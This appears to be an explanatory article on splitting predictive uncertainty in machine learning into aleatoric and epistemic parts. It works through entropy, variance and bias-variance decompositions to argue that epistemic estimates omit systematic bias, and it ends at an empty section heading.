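# Why splitting predictive uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts can be incomplete

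## How predictive uncertainty is split in two

Many machine-learning models output probabilities as well as answers. An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label for a photograph. A weather model may forecast tomorrow's temperature with a margin around it. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the outcome for a particular input after the model has made its prediction. Researchers commonly divide it into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) comes from randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek word for knowledge) comes from not knowing the true probabilities of the outcomes.

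Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can offer better than even odds on whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who speaks no Swahili might also give even odds on whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it.

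The source of a prediction's uncertainty doesn't always matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede a point Bayesian statisticians often make, that someone who must bet right now needs only the odds. The source starts to matter when the bet can wait, or when money spent on more data might improve it. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) describes a camera that inspects manufactured parts. If dust and an impurity look identical from the camera's angle, ten thousand more labelled photographs from that angle will not help tell them apart, but a person can pick the part up and turn it over to check.

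### Two definitions of epistemic uncertainty

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than their use in machine learning. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace them to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1975 distinguished probability as a stable frequency from probability as a degree of belief, and then to work on risk from the 1990s onwards. Engineers had practical reasons to make the split. The 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste, had to cover 10,000 years. As *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes, the analysts separated the disruptions that chance might bring over that period from their own uncertainty about many of the inputs. A panel of the US National Academies that reviewed methods for earthquake hazard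 analysis noted that a rigorous separation took far more expertise than most such studies had, and it questioned whether the classification was unique and clear.

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives a widely cited definition. An uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends on the model and the modeller. The paper also warns that mislabelling can lead to errors, because shared ignorance makes events dependent. If nobody knows how strong a batch of steel is, for instance, all the beams cut from it may turn out weak together, and an engineer who treats their failures as independent will underestimate the danger.

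The distinction entered machine learning in the 2010s, and *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought it to a wide audience. The paper defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model that "can be explained away given enough data".

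Epistemic uncertainty has two definitions in current use. Under the first, it is ignorance of the true outcome probabilities, whatever the cause. Under the second, it is whatever uncertainty more data would remove. Authors often give both together, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman do in their passage about the Swahili word, a pairing that a 2025 review in *Machine Learning* points out. People who favour the second definition also disagree about what can reduce the uncertainty. Kendall and Gal mention only data, while Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), also count a better-specified model and a different learning algorithm. The two definitions need not agree, since a straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however many points it gets.

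Under both definitions, the split depends on which inputs the model receives. Henning notes that a coin's flight obeys classical mechanics, so measuring how it is thrown turns a 50/50 chance into a problem of learning physics. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Richer inputs shrink the aleatoric part and usually enlarge the epistemic part, because there is more to learn. In practice, researchers fix the inputs first and count as aleatoric everything those inputs leave undetermined.

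### First-order predictions and second-order distributions

An ordinary classifier produces a first-order prediction, which is one probability distribution over outcomes for a given input. Its last layer, usually a function called softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers do not indicate how well founded the prediction is, although users often treat them as a measure of confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image network misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% probability and one as a stone wall with 88%.

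A single distribution over outcomes cannot distinguish knowing that the chances are equal from not knowing the chances, which the statistician Ronald Fisher insisted are quite different states of knowledge. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another has never seen it and regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Both assign probability one half to heads, so their distributions over heads and tails are identical. Recording the difference requires a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over first-order predictions. The first person's second-order distribution puts all its weight on the prediction "one half", while the second person's spreads its weight evenly over every prediction from "never heads" to "always heads".

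Several families of methods produce second-order distributions for neural networks.

- **Bayesian neural networks** replace each weight, an adjustable number inside the network, with a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data to a posterior, and every set of weights drawn from the posterior yields one first-order prediction. The exact calculation is intractable, so practitioners fit a simpler distribution to the posterior.
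- **Monte Carlo dropout** gets a similar effect from an ordinary network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, and interpret the scatter of the outputs as that of an approximate Bayesian posterior.
- **Deep ensembles** consist of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five as a default. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the training set, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and found that this made performance worse.
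- **Evidential deep learning** trains a single network to output the parameters of the second-order distribution directly. In classification this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities, as Sensoy and colleagues (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed.

A smaller literature uses credal sets, which are unweighted sets of probability distributions. The formulas below apply to second-order distributions. They are easiest to follow for a finite ensemble, where they average over the members. The other methods use the same formulas but average over draws or over the Dirichlet distribution instead.

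### The entropy split for classification

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives the two decompositions that most later work uses, one for entropy and one for variance.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible outcomes y.

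Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and its largest possible value for two outcomes is log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Let an ensemble have M members, let pₘ be the prediction of member m for some input, and let p̄ be the average of these predictions. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(p̄). Depeweg and colleagues reason that fixing the weights removes all uncertainty about them, so any entropy left in the prediction must come from noise. The aleatoric estimate is therefore the average of the members' entropies, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). The epistemic estimate is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric estimate.

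The remainder has a meaning of its own. Since p̄(y) is the average of the pₘ(y), the total can also take the form

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log p̄(y),

and subtracting the average entropy from this gives

epistemic estimate = (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log ( pₘ(y) / p̄(y) ).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average to member m, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. The epistemic estimate averages this divergence over the members, so it is zero exactly when all the members agree. It is also the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe as the amount that seeing the true outcome would reveal about the weights.

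Take two members and a yes-or-no outcome. One member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member taken alone is fairly sure, with an entropy of 0.325, so the average entropy is 0.325 as well, and 0.368 remains for the epistemic estimate:

0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368.

If both members give 0.5, the average is again 0.5 and the total is again 0.693. Each member's entropy is now 0.693 too, and nothing remains:

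0.693 = 0.693 + 0.

These two ensembles have the same averaged prediction, and therefore the same total uncertainty. More than half of that total counts as epistemic in the ensemble whose members disagree, while all of it counts as aleatoric in the ensemble whose members agree.

### The variance split for regression

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature or the depth of a pixel, the usual measure is variance. Each member then needs to output a mean μ and also a noise variance σ². Nobody can supply correct answers for the noise variance, so the network has to learn it indirectly. Kendall and Gal and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues all train on essentially the same loss for each example:

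(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

A large σ² shrinks the squared-error term on the left but raises the term on the right, so the network can't lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a given mean, the σ² that minimises the loss at an input is the average squared error there, which includes any error in the mean itself.

The split follows from the law of total variance. A prediction from the whole ensemble amounts to picking a member at random and then drawing an outcome from that member's distribution. The variance of such a draw is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y. For member m the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ², so over the ensemble

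total variance = (average of σₘ²) + (average of μₘ² − μ̄²),

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The left-hand bracket is the average noise variance, which serves as the aleatoric estimate. The right-hand bracket is the variance of the members' means around μ̄, and it serves as the epistemic estimate.

Suppose two members have means of 1 and 3, and both have a noise variance of 0.5. The average mean is 2. The means lie one unit either side of it, so their variance is 1, and

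1.5 = 0.5 + 1.

Depeweg and colleagues point out that variances are in squared units, which can be awkward, and suggest taking square roots. The total then becomes about 1.22 in the original units, and the two parts become 0.71 and 1, which no longer add up to the total.

### Scoring a prediction against the true probabilities

Both splits can be computed from the second-order distribution alone. Judging a prediction against the true probabilities requires other tools, which the arguments in the rest of the literature rely on heavily.

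A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest, in expectation, when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7, and the outcome is counted as 1 for rain and 0 for dry. A forecast of q then has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which falls as q rises, so a forecaster minimizes it by exaggerating the chance of rain to 1. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper, and so is the Brier score, which squares the differences. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the same as log loss, so their training rewards true probabilities, at least in expectation.

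Even a perfect forecast has some expected loss when the outcome is random. With log loss, a forecast of 0.7 for an event of probability 0.7 loses 0.611 nats on average, which is the entropy of the true distribution. A forecast of 0.9 for the same event loses 0.765. The difference, 0.154, is the excess risk, which is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss possible given the true outcome probabilities. Every proper scoring rule has a corresponding divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions, and at any single input the excess risk equals the divergence between the truth and the prediction. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss and a squared difference for the Brier score.

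*On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2024) labels one part of the expected loss, the entropy of the true distribution, as aleatoric uncertainty, and the other part, the prediction's divergence from that distribution, as epistemic uncertainty. This measures epistemic uncertainty under the first definition, ignorance of the true probabilities, but those probabilities are known only in simulations.

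The entropy split has exactly the same form. If the prediction of member m were the truth and the forecaster announced the average p̄, the expected log loss would be H(pₘ) plus the divergence between pₘ and p̄. Averaging this loss over all members gives the entropy split, term by term. The epistemic estimate is therefore the expected excess risk of the averaged prediction, assuming the truth is one of the members, picked at random. Hüllermeier interprets it similarly, as the log loss that one could expect to save by learning which first-order prediction is right.

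### What people use the estimates for

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer the cases with the highest uncertainty and pass them on. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands doubtful ones to a clerk. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the epistemic estimate should be high. Active learning starts from a small labelled set and uses the epistemic estimate to choose which examples to label next.

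The case for splitting is clearest in active learning, where the aim is to label the examples that should teach the model most about its weights. Depeweg and colleagues show that the expected reduction in the entropy of the weights from labelling an example equals its epistemic estimate. They compared choosing examples by this estimate with choosing them by total uncertainty on three small simulated problems, over 150 rounds of labelling. On a curve whose noise varied from place to place, the epistemic estimate gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for total uncertainty. On a simulated system with more complicated random dynamics, the figures were 1.18 and 0.57. On a problem in which the outcome jumped between two curves, there was almost no gain (−2.04 against −2.06) because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. They also used the split in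 reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and error, to let an expert set separately how much to avoid noisy outcomes and how much to avoid places where the model may be wrong.

Kendall and Gal applied the distinction to a network that labels every pixel in street scenes. The aleatoric estimate was high along the edges of objects and for distant objects. The epistemic estimate was high on pixels that were hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to identify. They concluded that training on very large image collections removes most epistemic uncertainty, so modelling aleatoric uncertainty is more useful in that setting, but that the aleatoric estimate alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data.

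*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, tested methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a software package of the same name. In selective prediction, a single ordinary network was hard to beat, and the evidential methods did worse than it throughout. In detecting images of a clearly different kind, deep ensembles did much better than the single network, and the evidential methods were again among the worst. These rankings are only indirect evidence about the split. The selective-prediction test used total uncertainty wherever a method defined it, so it barely tested the division into parts. The detection test checks whether strange images get higher epistemic estimates than familiar ones, so a method can pass it even if its estimates are much too low everywhere.

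Jiménez and colleagues count almost 40,000 citations to the most prominent recent papers that propose such methods. They argue that the epistemic estimates leave out the model's systematic error and capture only some of the variation in its predictions. The algebra holds for any set of members. If two members both give 0.5 to an event whose true probability is 0.9, the split assigns 0.693 nats to aleatoric uncertainty and 0 to epistemic, although the excess risk of their shared prediction is 0.368 nats, the same as the epistemic estimate for the disagreeing pair. The split is an exact identity about a second-order distribution, but it can be an incomplete account of what the model gets wrong about the world.

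## How systematic error is left out and recorded as noise

Jiménez and colleagues base the first half of their argument on errors that all members of an ensemble share. They compare the two-part split with an older identity from statistics, which divides a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over training sets and random seeds. The aleatoric estimate corresponds to the noise and the epistemic estimate to all or some of the variance, but no estimate corresponds to the bias. Some of the bias then ends up in the aleatoric estimate, where it looks like randomness in the world.

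### Noise, bias and variance

Take one input whose outcome y equals a true mean f plus random noise, with average zero and variance σ². A training run produces a prediction f̂ for this input. Another training set or another random seed would produce a different one, so let f̄ be the average prediction over all such runs. The error on a new outcome is the sum of three differences:

y − f̂ = (y − f) + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂).

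Squaring the sum gives three squares and three products, and the products all average to zero. The noise y − f has average zero and is independent of the training run, which eliminates the two products that contain it. In the remaining product, f − f̄ is a fixed number and f̄ − f̂ averages to zero by the definition of f̄. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + (f − f̄)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)²,

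or noise plus squared bias plus variance. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace the identity's arrival in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues.

Suppose the noise variance is 1, the average prediction is 0.5 below the true mean, and the predictions have a variance of 0.2. The expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45. A perfect model would still have an expected error of 1, so the excess risk is 0.45, of which 0.25 is squared bias. If epistemic uncertainty means ignorance of the true outcome probabilities, it should include the whole 0.45.

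### The same identity for predicted probabilities

Predicted probabilities obey an identity of the same form, with divergences in place of squared differences. The divergences that belong to proper scoring rules are called Bregman divergences. To build one, take a strictly convex function F, draw its tangent at the prediction q, and measure how far F lies above that tangent at the truth p. For a single number this is

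D(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − F′(q)(p − q).

Setting F(p) = p² gives the squared difference (p − q)², and setting F to the negative entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that covers every loss of this kind and notes that the result was already known.

For log loss the proof takes only a few lines. Fix a prediction q and average over outcomes drawn from the true distribution p. The expected loss is H(p) + D(p, q), the entropy of the truth plus the excess risk. Now let q vary from one training run to the next. The divergence is Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log q(y), so its average over runs depends on the predictions only through the average of log q(y). Define a central prediction c by taking that average for each outcome, exponentiating it, and dividing by the constant Z that makes the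 results sum to one:

c(y) = exp(average of log q(y)) / Z.

The average of log q(y) is then log c(y) + log Z, and substituting this gives

average of D(p, q) = D(p, c) − log Z.

This holds whatever p is. Setting p equal to c makes D(p, c) zero, so −log Z must be the average of D(c, q), which measures how widely the predictions scatter around their centre. Altogether,

expected log loss = H(p) + D(p, c) + average of D(c, q).

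The three terms are again noise, bias and variance. Suppose two training runs are equally likely, and one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. The central prediction is 0.75, slightly above the ordinary average of 0.7. If the true probability is 0.5, the bias is 0.1438 nats and the variance is 0.1116 nats. Bias and variance add up to 0.2554 nats, the average of the two runs' excess risks (0.5108 and 0).

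The epistemic estimate from the entropy split is similar but not identical to this variance term. It measures each member's divergence from the ordinary average, with the two arguments in the opposite order from the variance term. For the pair of predictions above, the epistemic estimate is 0.102 nats and the variance term is 0.112 nats.

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended the identity to all strictly proper scoring rules, including those that score a whole continuous distribution. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considered continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when the prediction matches the target exactly. He proved that, among these, only Bregman divergences, up to an invertible change of variables, divide cleanly into noise, bias and variance. Absolute error and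 a count of wrong answers do not divide this way, so the argument of Jiménez and colleagues applies to errors in probabilities but does not carry over directly to accuracy.

### Why neither estimate covers the bias

Heskes's clean division requires, among other things, that the variance term not depend on the true outcomes. Anyone can therefore estimate the variance without knowing those outcomes, but the variance alone contains no information about how far the predictions are from them.

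| Part of the expected error | What it compares | Counterpart in the two-part split |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Outcomes with their true probabilities | Aleatoric estimate |
| Bias | The average prediction with the truth | None |
| Variance | Individual predictions with their average | Epistemic estimate |

A better formula for splitting a second-order distribution would not fill the gap in the table, because the aleatoric and epistemic estimates depend only on the members' outputs. If a regression ensemble is right on average, adding 0.3 to every member's predicted mean raises the expected squared error by 0.09. Both estimates stay the same, because the differences between members and their noise variances have not changed. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty is "fundamentally unattainable", since second-order representations have no access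 to the true distribution.

That conclusion is strongest for methods that have only the second-order distribution to work with. Other evidence can reveal bias, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing it separately, either by checking the model's errors on data held back from training or by using expert knowledge of the subject.

Disagreement between members may also track bias in practice, though it doesn't have to. In *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, Chen and colleagues found that in ensembles of deep classifiers, the squared bias is roughly equal to the variance at each point the ensemble classifies correctly. They show that this follows if the models are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A user of a calibrated ensemble could therefore learn something about its bias from its disagreement. But the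 finding doesn't cover the points the ensemble gets wrong, where a warning would be most useful. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all members share exactly, because the variance is then zero.

The variance term can still rank risky cases well. On severely corrupted images, Gruber and Buettner had to discard the 7% or so of samples with the highest variance term to get back to the classifier's normal accuracy. When they ranked samples by the classifier's own confidence instead, they had to discard about 14%.

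### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty further, into five sources.

- Approximation error is the excess loss of the best model in the chosen class, such as the best straight line for a curved relationship.
- Estimation bias is the rest of the bias, the systematic difference between the average trained model and the best model in the class. It comes from finite data and from regularisation, which is any technique that holds a model back from fitting its training data too closely.
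- Data variance is variation in predictions across possible training sets. Jiménez and colleagues call it "data uncertainty", a name that other authors use for aleatoric uncertainty.
- Procedural variance is variation in predictions from random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.
- Distribution shift is a change between the data used for training and the data that the model meets later.

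The bias consists of approximation error and estimation bias, and the variance consists of data variance and procedural variance. The identity has no separate term for distribution shift. If the outcome probabilities change after training, the identity still holds with the new probabilities as the truth, and the bias changes as a result.

Large neural networks can in theory approximate almost any function, so their approximation error should be close to zero. Jiménez and colleagues therefore think estimation bias deserves more attention than it gets in deep learning. This bias is hard to avoid because a network trained on limited data needs some regularisation to learn anything useful.

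Estimation bias can be negative, so the five terms in the list do not always all add to the error. Brown and Ali define estimation bias as the risk of the averaged model minus the risk of the best model in the class, and the averaged model need not belong to the class. They illustrate this with regression stumps, which are decision trees with a single split that predict one value below a threshold and another above it. Averaging two of their stumps, with thresholds at 1.6 and 2.1, gives a model with three levels. No single stump can produce this model, and it fits their data better than any stump could.

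Brown and Ali also ran a simulation with regression trees of increasing depth. The bias fell to zero beyond a depth of about six because a negative estimation bias cancelled out the approximation error, which was still above zero. Zero bias therefore did not mean that the trees could represent the truth. The expected estimation error cannot be negative, so whenever its bias component is below zero, its variance component must be positive and at least as large in magnitude. This cancellation cannot happen with logistic regression or other generalised linear models, whose estimation bias they prove is never negative. In ordinary least squares the estimation bias is exactly zero, so the bias consists entirely of approximation error.

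Estimation bias can be negative, which complicates the list of sources but does not weaken the main argument. The total bias is a divergence, so it is never negative. Even an epistemic estimate that measured the variance perfectly would therefore equal the excess risk only when the total bias was zero, and would otherwise underestimate it.

### How bias inflates the noise estimate

Leaving the bias out would be less of a problem if it simply went missing. In regression it usually reappears as noise. Recall the loss that networks minimise when they predict both a mean μ and a noise variance. Write s for the variance that the network outputs, to keep it apart from the true noise variance σ². The loss for one example is

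(y − μ)² / (2s) + ½ log s.

Hold the mean fixed and average over the outcomes that could occur at this input. The average of (y − μ)² is σ² + (f − μ)², because the noise averages to zero and the product term vanishes as before. The expected loss is therefore

[σ² + (f − μ)²] / (2s) + ½ log s.

Its slope with respect to s is −[σ² + (f − μ)²] / (2s²) + 1 / (2s), which is zero when

s = σ² + (f − μ)².

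*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best variance for the network to output is the true noise variance plus the squared error of its predicted mean. Jiménez and colleagues rely on this result.

Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member of an ensemble predicts a mean that is 0.3 too high. Each member then outputs a variance of 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10, so the aleatoric estimate is ten times the true noise variance. The epistemic estimate is 0 because the members agree.

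The total uncertainty is still correct. Outcomes fall at an average squared distance of 0.10 from the prediction, so the ensemble's margin of error is about as wide as it should be. But the split would mislead active learning. A method that looks for high epistemic estimates would pass over this input, because its uncertainty is recorded as noise that no amount of data could remove. Nine tenths of that uncertainty is actually systematic error, which more data or a better model might correct.

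The appendix of Jiménez and colleagues' paper gives the correct formula for the expected variance. Their main text gives it as the average of (y − f̂)² plus σ², which counts the noise twice because they use y for the noisy outcome. That version would give 0.11 in the example. The main-text formula is right in Zhang and colleagues' notation, where y is the clean value before any noise.

If the members disagree, some of the disagreement also ends up in the noise estimate. Suppose one member's mean is 0.2 too high and another's is 0.4 too high. Their estimated noise variances are 0.05 and 0.17, which average 0.11, and the variance of their means adds 0.01. The total is 0.12, but the expected squared error of the averaged prediction is only 0.10, because the split counts the disagreement twice, once in each part.

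Real networks learn the mean and the variance together, which can make the problem worse. In the loss above, the size of the gradient for the mean is the error divided by s. If s is ten times too large, the gradient is ten times too small, and the network corrects the mean more slowly. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which networks made worse predictions when they learned both together. Researchers have proposed training the mean first, reweighting the loss, or training in two stages. Jiménez and colleagues point out that these remedies can improve the mean but do not change the best s. The noise estimate still includes any error that remains in the mean.

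Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on a network that estimates depth from photographs of indoor rooms. They added artificial noise to the depth labels and then estimated the noise variance from the network's errors. For added variances of 0.01, 0.25 and 1.0, the estimates were 0.105, 0.344 and 1.093. The excess is between 0.093 and 0.095 each time, which matches the formula if the network's own squared error stays the same. Part of the excess could be noise that was already in the depth labels. That can't explain the overestimates on their simulated curve, where they knew all the noise. There, a five-member ensemble estimated a true variance of 0.5 as 2.53 and a true variance of 8 as 10.54.

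They also proposed a correction that assumes true noise averages to zero. In its simplest form, it subtracts the average error from the errors before computing their variance. On the depth labels, this lowered the estimate from 0.105 to 0.021. The correction removes a constant error but not one that varies across inputs. If the mean is 0.3 too high for half the inputs and 0.3 too low for the other half, the errors already average to zero, so the estimate stays at 0.10.

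### When the noise estimate is too low

The formula for s assumes that the product term vanishes, which happens only if the noise in an outcome is independent of the prediction for it. This is true of new outcomes, but the assumption often fails in practice because, during training, a network fits its variance to the same outcomes that it used to fit its mean.

A variance fitted to training errors can underestimate the error on new data, as the average of n observations shows. Each observation pulls the average a little towards itself, so the distances from the observations to their average come out too small. If the noise variance is σ², the mean square of these distances is σ²(1 − 1/n) in expectation, whereas the expected squared error on a new observation is σ²(1 + 1/n). With ten observations and σ² = 1, the expected fitted variance is 0.9, but the expected squared error on new data is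 1.1, which is also what the formula for s gives. A flexible network can underestimate the error much more. If its curve passes through every training point, all its training errors are zero, and it can keep lowering the loss by pushing s towards zero.

A network therefore overstates the noise if it fits its training data too loosely and understates it if it fits too closely. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate overstatement with a simulated curve, part of which is too steep for regularised networks to learn.

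A regression network can widen its noise variance without moving its mean, but a binary classifier outputs a single probability that determines both its prediction and its noise estimate. An error in that probability can make the noise estimate too high or too low. In both rows of this table, every ensemble member gives the same prediction, so the epistemic estimate is 0.

| True probability | Every member's prediction | True entropy (nats) | Aleatoric estimate (nats) | Excess risk (nats) |
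|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.199 | 0.611 | 0.201 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.611 | 0.199 | 0.324 |

Underconfident ensemble members make the outcome look about three times as random as it is, while overconfident members make it look about a third as random. In the overconfident case, the estimate of total uncertainty is also far too low. The members' predictions imply an expected log loss of 0.199, but the actual log loss is 0.935.

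Jiménez and colleagues write in their abstract that unaccounted bias leads to an overestimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and they do not limit this claim to regression. A weaker form holds for classifiers. Averaged over inputs, a calibrated classifier can overstate the noise but can't understate it. For example, a classifier may be too simple to separate two equally common kinds of input whose true probabilities of "yes" are 0.95 and 0.45. Its best single prediction for both is 0.7, which is calibrated because "yes" occurs 70% of the time. The aleatoric estimate is then 0.611 nats for every input, while the true entropies are 0.199 and 0.688, which average 0.443. The estimate is too high on average, even though it is too low for the second kind of input. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average probability is never less than the average of the entropies. An overconfident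 classifier, such as the one in the table, can understate the noise even on average.

### What regularisation does to the epistemic estimate

Jiménez and colleagues also say that bias makes methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty. This can happen in two ways. Bias alone doesn't change the epistemic estimate, as with the ensemble whose members all moved by 0.3, so the estimate is too low because it omits the bias. Regularisation adds bias and also lowers the estimate itself by reducing the variance.

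Suppose a quantity has a true mean of 1, and ten independent observations of it each have a noise variance of 1. Their average is unbiased and has a variance of 0.1, so its expected squared error as an estimate of the true mean is 0.1. Halving the average cuts its variance to a quarter, 0.025, but centres it on 0.5 instead of 1. This adds a squared bias of 0.25, so the expected squared error rises to 0.275. Variance alone would suggest that halving made the estimate four times better, although its expected squared error nearly tripled.

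A common form of regularisation can halve an average in this way. It adds a penalty to the training loss for large parameter values. If the loss is the sum of (yᵢ − m)² plus a penalty of λm², the best m is the sum of the ten observations divided by 10 + λ, so λ = 10 gives half the average. Other widely used methods have regularisation built in. Jiménez and colleagues name Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles trained on resampled data, and Bayesian neural networks, whose priors have the same effect.

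Regularisation is often a good idea. If the true mean were 0.3 instead of 1, halving the average would cut the expected squared error from 0.1 to 0.0475, and halving helps whenever the true mean is within about 0.55 of zero. But even with a true mean of 0.3, the variance of 0.025 accounts for only about half of the remaining error.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that this criticism holds the split to the wrong standard. A posterior distribution describes what someone should believe after seeing the data, given a model and a prior, and it contains all of that person's uncertainty about the parameters. It can't include a known bias, because a person who knew which way an estimate was wrong would correct it.

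The halved average supports this reply. Suppose the true mean has a normal prior centred on zero with a variance of 0.1. After ten observations with a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is exactly half the average of the observations. The posterior variance is 0.05, twice the 0.025 that came from repeated sampling, and the extra 0.025 accounts for bias. The squared bias of the halved average is a quarter of the squared true mean. Under the prior, the squared true mean averages 0.1, so the squared bias averages 0.025. For someone who accepts the prior, the posterior variance therefore includes both the sampling variance and the expected squared bias.

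The posterior holds the data fixed and averages over the true values that could have produced them, while the decomposition into noise, bias and variance holds the truth fixed and averages over the training sets it could produce. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error of the halved average is 0.275, more than five times the posterior variance of 0.05. If the true mean is 0, the error is 0.025, half the posterior variance. The posterior variance equals the expected squared error averaged over the prior, but it can be far from the error for a particular true mean. So the split can be complete as an account of belief, as the Bayesian claims, but it is incomplete as an account of error.

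The reply is less reassuring if nobody actually believes the prior. In the example, a true mean of 1 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and a careful statistician with reason to expect such values would have chosen a wider one. For large Bayesian neural networks, Jiménez and colleagues describe the choice of prior over the weights as quite arbitrary, and approximating the posterior adds further error.

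Like the prior, the model can be wrong. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the posterior narrows around the best line as the data accumulate. The epistemic estimate goes to zero, but the gap between the line and the curve remains, and the fitted noise variance includes it. This is coherent for someone who is certain that the relationship is a straight line.

People who use epistemic estimates usually want to know about error. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) treat the usual scores (mutual information and the variance of predictions) as estimates of regret, also called excess risk. They argue that researchers should test the scores by how well they identify regret. A post office that hands doubtful letters to a clerk needs to find the letters its machine will misread, and an estimate that is coherent given a poor prior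 will not identify them.

Jiménez and colleagues advise practitioners in safety-critical work to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. The true variance is a lower bound on the excess risk, because the bias term is never negative, but a method's estimate of the variance can exceed the excess risk. In the example, the posterior variance of 0.05 is twice the expected error when the true mean is 0.

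## Which variation each method records

Jiménez and colleagues base the second half of their argument on variance alone. Predictions vary because training sets differ and training involves random choices. Each method captures only part of this variation.

### Data variance and procedural variance

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, compare a single trained network with the average of all the networks that different seeds would produce from the same training set. The difference is the procedural part, which exists even with unlimited data. The average over seeds still depends on the training set, and the data part is the difference between that average and the predictor that unlimited data would give.

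The law of total variance turns these gaps into two terms that add up. Let f̂ be one network's prediction for some input, let f̄(D) be the average over seeds for a training set D, and let f̄ be the average over seeds and training sets together. Then

f̂ − f̄ = (f̂ − f̄(D)) + (f̄(D) − f̄).

Now square both sides and average. For a fixed D, the left-hand bracket averages to zero over seeds and the right-hand bracket is constant, so their product vanishes. This leaves

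total variance = average over D of (variance over seeds) + variance over D of f̄(D),

which is procedural variance plus data variance.

Suppose there are only two possible training sets, A and B, and two possible seeds. A network trained on A predicts 1 or 3, depending on the seed, and a network trained on B predicts 4 or 6. The variance over seeds is 1 for each training set. The averages over seeds are 2 and 5, and their variance is 2.25, so the total variance is 3.25.

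### What a deep ensemble records

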